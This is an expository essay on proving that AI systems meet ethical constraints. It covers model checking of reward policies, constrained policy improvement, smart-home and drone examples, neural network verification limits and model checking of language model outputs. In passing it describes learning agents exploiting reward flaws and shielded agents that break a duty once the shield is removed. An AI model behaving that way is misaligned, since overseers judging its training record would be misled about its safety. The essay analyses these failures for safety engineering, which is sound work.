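Counting failures in tests becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. If the drone makes 1,000 independent flights without crossing the playground, its makers can be 95% confident that it crosses on fewer than about 0.3% of flights. For the same confidence in a rate below one in a million, they would need about three million flights without a failure, all in conditions like those the drone will meet in use. A proof covers every flight that the model allows. *PROMISE* (2026), a paper on automating such proofs, gives examples of software that engineers have verified, including a file system and the core of an operating system. However, people wrote those programs line by line, which is not how a learned policy is made.

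### Checking what a reward implies

In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever its best strategy guarantees. Their first algorithm checks whether an agent has a particular duty of this kind:

1. Describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process.
2. Compute the policy with the highest expected long-run reward.
3. Delete every action that this policy would not take, which leaves a model with chance in it but no choices.
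4. Use Storm, a program that analyses such models, to check whether the required property holds, such as a chance of at least 75% of never entering the playground.

If two policies tie for best, the algorithm keeps only one of them. Under the logic's definition, an agent has a duty to bring about a result only if every optimal policy guarantees it, so the algorithm could report a duty that the agent doesn't have. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that engineers could change the algorithm to check every optimal policy.

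The method was tested on a standard control problem, in which a cart moves to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The model had 50,000 states, 15 actions per state and more than three million transitions. The published times for checking a duty range from 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor that was already old. The formulas were about the pole's angle and the cart's position, so the experiment gives evidence about the method's speed and the size of model it can handle, but not about ethics.

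The algorithm works out the best policy itself, so it checks the reward rather than the trained drone. A drone whose policy is close to the best one might still cross the playground. To check the drone they have, engineers would need to keep that drone's actions in step 3.

The method can also handle duties that arise when something has gone wrong, like those that led to a contradiction in the case of the surgeon Jones. In one test, the drone had a duty to fly to a checkpoint, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas forced it north instead. They then confirmed that, from its new position, the drone ought to head back to the start.

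A failed check is informative for a utilitarian. If the reward is meant to be total welfare and the check fails because maximising it sends a drone over a playground, then either the designers left the children out of the reward or the flight does more good than harm, but the check doesn't show which.

### Changing the policy until it complies

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's second algorithm changes the policy without changing the reward. They tested it on the drone in high wind, where each move succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise takes the drone in an unintended direction. The policy consists of 64 probabilities, one for each of four actions in each of 16 states. The algorithm can calculate which small changes to these probabilities would best keep the drone away from the playground, and which would most increase its expected reward. These changes usually conflict, and the researchers compared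 three ways of trading them off.

| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward, ignoring the playground | Near 0 | 142 |
| Best compliant blend of the safest policy and the highest-reward one | Near 100% | About 110 |
| Changes that average the two aims | Almost 100% | Just under 110 |
| Changes for safety when below 75%, otherwise for reward | About 75% | Almost 120 |

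The last method does best because it makes the drone only as safe as the duty requires. Complying with the duty still lowers the drone's score of 142 by about 22 points. A utilitarian who believed that the reward already included everyone's welfare would have to reject the change because it lowers the total. A utilitarian who suspected that the reward left something out might accept the change as a safeguard, but would rather correct the reward.

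In another experiment, the agents had to discover the rewards by exploring. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas generated 24 random grids containing coins worth 5 points each, and gave the agents a duty to avoid the coins with a probability above 75%. While the agents explored, a "shield" blocked any move that would break the duty. With the alternating method, their chance of complying rose but levelled off a little short of the target. When the agents learned only from reward, the shield prevented violations, but their chance of complying without it fell below 20% on average because they had never needed to learn to avoid the coins themselves.

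Anyone who judged those agents by their training record would have been badly misled. An analysis of the policy exposed the problem, but a few test runs without the shield would have done so too. The mistake would have been to watch the agent with the shield and then use it without one. An engineer who proved something about the shielded agent could make the same mistake.

### Maximising reward within a constraint

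In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) build the constraint into the search for a good policy. They imagine a home-care robot that earns more reward the faster it reminds someone to take her medication, helps her shower and makes breakfast. Under social norms, breakfast usually follows the shower and she may linger over her coffee. They would state such norms in logic because a reward that balances them all is hard to design. A utilitarian would count her enjoyment of the coffee toward the total, but might agree that a rule is easier to write than a measure of that enjoyment.

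The algorithm starts with a policy that meets the constraint and goes through the states one at a time. In each state it discards the actions that leave too low a chance of meeting the constraint, and switches to the best remaining action if that raises the expected reward. It stops when a full pass through the states changes nothing, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many policies and each change raises the expected reward.

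Makarova and Abbas proved that the algorithm's final policy meets the constraint and is a local maximum, meaning that no change to the action in a single state would raise the expected reward without breaking the constraint. A local maximum need not be the best policy, or even a good one. In a six-state example, the algorithm started from a policy worth 14.64, improved it to 26.03 and stopped. The best policy that met the constraint was worth 78.71. The algorithm missed it because the two policies differed in two states, and the algorithm changes only one state's action at a time. If those numbers measured welfare, a policy that satisfies the theorem would produce about a third of the welfare possible under the constraint.

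Occasional random changes help the algorithm escape such dead ends. On a harder constraint in the same small world, the best setting found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs. With unlimited time, the algorithm would eventually find the best policy, but Makarova and Abbas admit that this is little better than trying every policy.

The proof that each change preserves the constraint also seems to have a gap. Suppose a robot must have at least a 50% chance of delivering some medicine. From the start, it has a 50% chance of reaching a junction and otherwise gets stuck. At the junction, one road always leads to the patient, while the other earns more reward but leads there only half the time. With the reliable road, the robot's overall chance is 50%, which is just enough. The published algorithm checks only the chance of success from the junction, which is also 50% for the other road, so it allows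 the switch. The overall chance then drops to 25%. Recalculating the chance from the start before accepting each change would fix this.

A mistake like this is easy to miss in a proof written for human readers, but a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, would have rejected it. Such checking used to take too much labour for most projects. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), AI models became good enough in late 2025 that researchers now routinely use them to write formal proofs. Nobody has to trust the model, because the proof assistant rejects bad proofs. According to the essay, people must now take more care over the specification, the statement they want to prove, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement will pass.

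### Logic for the principle, data for the facts

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose using logic to state an ethical principle and data to supply the facts needed to apply it. In the earlier *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim relied on the human programmer for those facts. The later proposal gets many of these facts from machine learning and from surveys of what people do and expect.

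A "test proposition" is a claim about the world that must be true if a plan is ethical. Suppose an ambulance driver plans to use the siren whenever it would save time, even without an emergency. The driver's reasons must still hold if everyone acts on them, so the test proposition is that sirens would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip. If data suggest that other motorists would start to ignore sirens, the proposition is probably false and the plan unethical.

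Their utilitarian test compares an action's expected utility with that of its alternatives, so a learned estimate can decide the case of the driver who joins a main road without waiting for a gap. Suppose that the driver is a self-driving car, that pulling out saves the people in it and those queuing behind it time worth 1 unit of welfare, that a crash costs 2,000 units, and that waiting counts as 0. If *q* is the chance of a crash, pulling out passes the test only if:

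**1 − 2,000q ≥ 0**

So *q* must be no more than 1 in 2,000. A network trained on recordings of local traffic might estimate it at 1 in 10,000 in a city where drivers expect cars to pull out and make room for them. Pulling out is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the car may go. In a city where nobody expects it, the estimate might be 1 in 500. Pulling out is then worth 1 − 4 = −3, and the same principle requires the car to wait because the learned estimate is higher.

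Estimating the chance of a crash takes a lot of data. If the researchers have seen 1,000 cars pull out without a crash, the true chance could still be as high as 1 in 333, which is too dangerous. They would need to see about 6,000 cars pull out without a crash to be 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 2,000.

The formula adds a clear separation between principle and fact to the arithmetic. If the car causes a crash, investigators know which number to examine, and engineers can improve the estimate without changing the ethical principle. Kim and colleagues go further and argue that the part of a system that makes ethical decisions must consist of explicit rules, because their principles judge plans of the form "if these facts hold, do this". But they also mention that engineers can extract approximate rules from a trained network and judge those. The network then doesn't have to reason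 in logic, but the verdict applies to it only as far as the extracted rules match what it does.

### Juno and the house that would not evacuate

Even a machine that stores its principles explicitly needs checking. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) combined HERA, the library that adds up utilities, with a model checker that examines every possible run of a program. The combined system can change its rules when its circumstances change, and the model checker can verify that it respects people's main values in every context. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) give this re-implementation of HERA the name Juno and use it to argue that asking people to approve a machine's values isn't enough.

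The evidence is the smart home whose double-effect rule keeps the lights off during a fire at night. The entries in its model looked sensible, and many people would have approved them. The fault appears when someone checks whether the house always evacuates people during a fire, day or night.

A utilitarian rule would not make this mistake. In Juno's model, having the lights on counts −1 and people being safe counts +10.

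| What the house does at night | Total |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Turns on the lights only | −1 |
| Tries to evacuate in the dark | 0 |
| Turns on the lights and evacuates | 9 |

But suppose a designer tired of false alarms had scored the disruption of an evacuation at −12. The last total would be −3, and the house would correctly calculate that it should leave everyone inside. The same check would catch the mistaken score.

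Dennis and Fisher want engineers to prove both that a program applies its ethical theory correctly and that it does the right thing in particular scenarios, such as a fire. The second proof matters because a machine can apply its theory correctly and still leave people in a burning house. As an example of the first kind, they studied a robot governed by Asimov's laws of robotics and checked every possible ranking of two or three available tasks. They proved that the robot would choose a task that broke the third law, which tells it to protect itself, only if every alternative broke one of the two more important laws. The utilitarian equivalent is proving that a machine never chooses an action when another would produce more total utility. For systems that learn their ethics entirely from data, Dennis and Fisher accept that formal proof may be out of reach for now, but the same scenarios can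 serve as tests.

### The case for hybrids

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) argue in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* that most attempts to build moral machines rely too heavily on either rules or learning. Regulators can easily inspect rules, but rules are hard to write for open-ended situations and can contradict one another. Learning systems adapt to new situations and pick up preferences nobody has put into words, but they need a lot of experience, can exploit flaws in their reward and come without guarantees. The paper recommends stating the principle explicitly and letting the machine learn how to act on it.

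In one example, a supervisor written in deontic logic removes every option that breaks a norm before the learning agent acts. If that would leave no options, it permits a more relaxed set. This is a drawback for a machine meant to maximise welfare, because the supervisor may remove the best option before welfare totals are compared.

The other examples from Tennant and colleagues don't use logic. In Constitutional AI, a method for training language models, the principles are written in English, and one model uses them to judge another model's answers. In the social dilemma games, the principle is a reward equal to the sum of the players' payoffs. Tennant and colleagues make a good case for explicit principles, but these don't have to be written as logical formulas.

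### What a proof about a learned system covers

A proof about a policy depends on a model of the world. Suppose the drone's route takes it past the playground for five moves, and on each move the wind has a 5% chance of blowing it in. The chance of getting past safely is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so engineers can prove that the drone meets a 75% requirement. But if the wind's true chance is 6% per move, the drone gets past safely only 73% of the time, and the guarantee is false even though every step of the proof is valid.

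The utilities are assumptions too. When the policy is a neural network, the simplified model that engineers check may also not match the network. In the balancing experiment, Storm checked only the table of 50,000 states, an approximation that a program had compiled from recordings of random actions, though Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider such tables accurate.

Tests, unlike proofs, can easily miss rare failures. A drone on a test flight meets real wind, so its makers don't have to model the wind correctly, but they will probably never see a failure that happens once in a million flights. Combining tests with proofs can help. Suppose the drone crashes only if three separate safety systems fail at once, and each fails 1% of the time. Measuring the one-in-a-million risk of a crash directly would take millions of test flights, but engineers can measure each system's failure rate in a few thousand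 trials and prove that a crash requires all three to fail. The resulting risk estimate still assumes that the failures are independent, and a lightning strike might cause all three.

### How large a system engineers can verify

Researchers hold a yearly contest for programs that prove properties of neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the largest network in the latest contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A typical task is to prove that no small change to one particular picture would change the network's answer. A network for avoiding aircraft collisions, where the ethical stakes are more obvious, had only 13,000 parameters. The field is moving quickly, and researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-placed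 program in two months with Anthropic's coding agent. But Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

They also describe a rounding problem that is unrelated to size. Many verification programs assume that networks use exact numbers, but computers round them. Near a borderline, rounding can determine whether an apparent counterexample is real. The organisers tightened their rules in 2026 because, under the old ones, a proof of a claim and a counterexample to it could both have counted as correct.

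Current language models are much larger than the contest's networks; the open model gpt-oss-120b has more than 800 times as many parameters as the largest of them. The properties to be checked are also harder to specify. "No small change to this picture alters the label" is easy to write as a formula about a network's inputs and outputs, but nobody has such a formula for "this advice produces the most welfare".

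*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies model checking directly to language models. It treats each piece of text a model might write as a state and uses the model checker Storm to calculate the chance of reaching a certain kind of text. In one test, the prompt for Mistral-7B was "The player won because", and the check covered the next five tokens, which are words or parts of words. The chance was 3.65% for text that leaned towards men and 0.3% for text that leaned towards women. Building and checking the 255,085 states for the first figure took more than 13 hours.

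These figures are exact only for the text that the checker followed. At each step, it kept the most likely tokens until their probabilities added up to 80%, with a maximum of 15 tokens. After five steps, it might have followed as little as a third of the model's possible output, measured by probability, or less where 15 tokens fell short of 80%. The result also applies to only one prompt. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with near-synonyms in a similar test, the probabilities changed considerably. A model that advises people about welfare has to handle any prompt and may write thousands of tokens before giving its advice. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) seeks a more general approach by matching types of language model to simpler machines that theorists already understand, but this theory is still at an early stage.

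Nobody can currently prove that a leading language model will follow a utilitarian principle, or any other moral principle, in every situation a user might describe. Giving the machine axioms wouldn't solve this problem if a language model still had to translate the user's description into formulas, because the proof wouldn't cover the translation. However, engineers can leave the final choice to a short program they can verify, and test the model that supplies the program with welfare figures.
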